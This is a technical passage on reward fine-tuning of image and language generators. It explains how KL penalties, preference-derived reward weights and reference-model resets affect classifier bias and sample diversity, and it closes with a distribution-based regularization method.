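Korbak and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models. Even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, maximising it without a KL penalty makes the model produce only the highest-scoring answer. That may satisfy a user who wants one good summary, but it is a failure if the user wants realistic samples.

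The two cases also differ in how the weight is chosen. If the prior and the classifier are correct, probability theory fixes the classifier's weight at 1, but it sets no such weight for a preference score. Suppose people prefer image A to an equally common image B three times out of four. The usual preference model then gives A a reward ln 3 higher than B's, and training with b = 1 would make A three times as common as B. But the preference doesn't imply that three is the right ratio, so the developer has to choose b by deciding how much variety to give up for a higher score.

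For this reason, resetting the reference model, a remedy for over-optimised reward models, can make a classifier's bias worse, even though it may help a language model find better answers. With log-confidence as the reward and b = 1, one round of ideal training gives exactly the target conditional distribution, so there is nothing left to improve. If the developer then resets the reference to the new model and trains again, the second round applies the classifier's factor again. The output becomes the sharpened distribution with s = 2, which has too few grey shapes.

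A KL penalty does not correct errors in the classifier either. He et al. show that if two images are equally probable under the reference model, the optimal generator produces the one with the higher proxy score more often, even if its true quality is lower. The penalty limits how strongly the error affects the output but leaves the ranking unchanged. Retraining the classifier on generated images can correct such errors, but only if people check the labels instead of using the requested class as the label for every image, as in AC-GAN.

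Even a strict limit on KL divergence does little to protect rare examples. If a generator drops a fraction f of a class and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL divergence of its output from the real class is −log₂(1 − f) bits. Removing a group that makes up 1% of the class therefore produces a divergence of only about 0.014 bits, while choosing the best of 96 images can produce up to 5.2 bits.

Rewards that depend on the whole set of images are a more direct remedy. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) adds a term to each image's reward that depends on how the generator's overall output differs from the pretrained model's. The method reached the same peak reward as KL-penalised training, with up to 29% more diversity and no greater drift. Its accuracy still depends on the reference distribution and the features used to compare images.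 If those features don't distinguish a grey shape in the snow from a clear husky, the added reward won't bring the grey shapes back.
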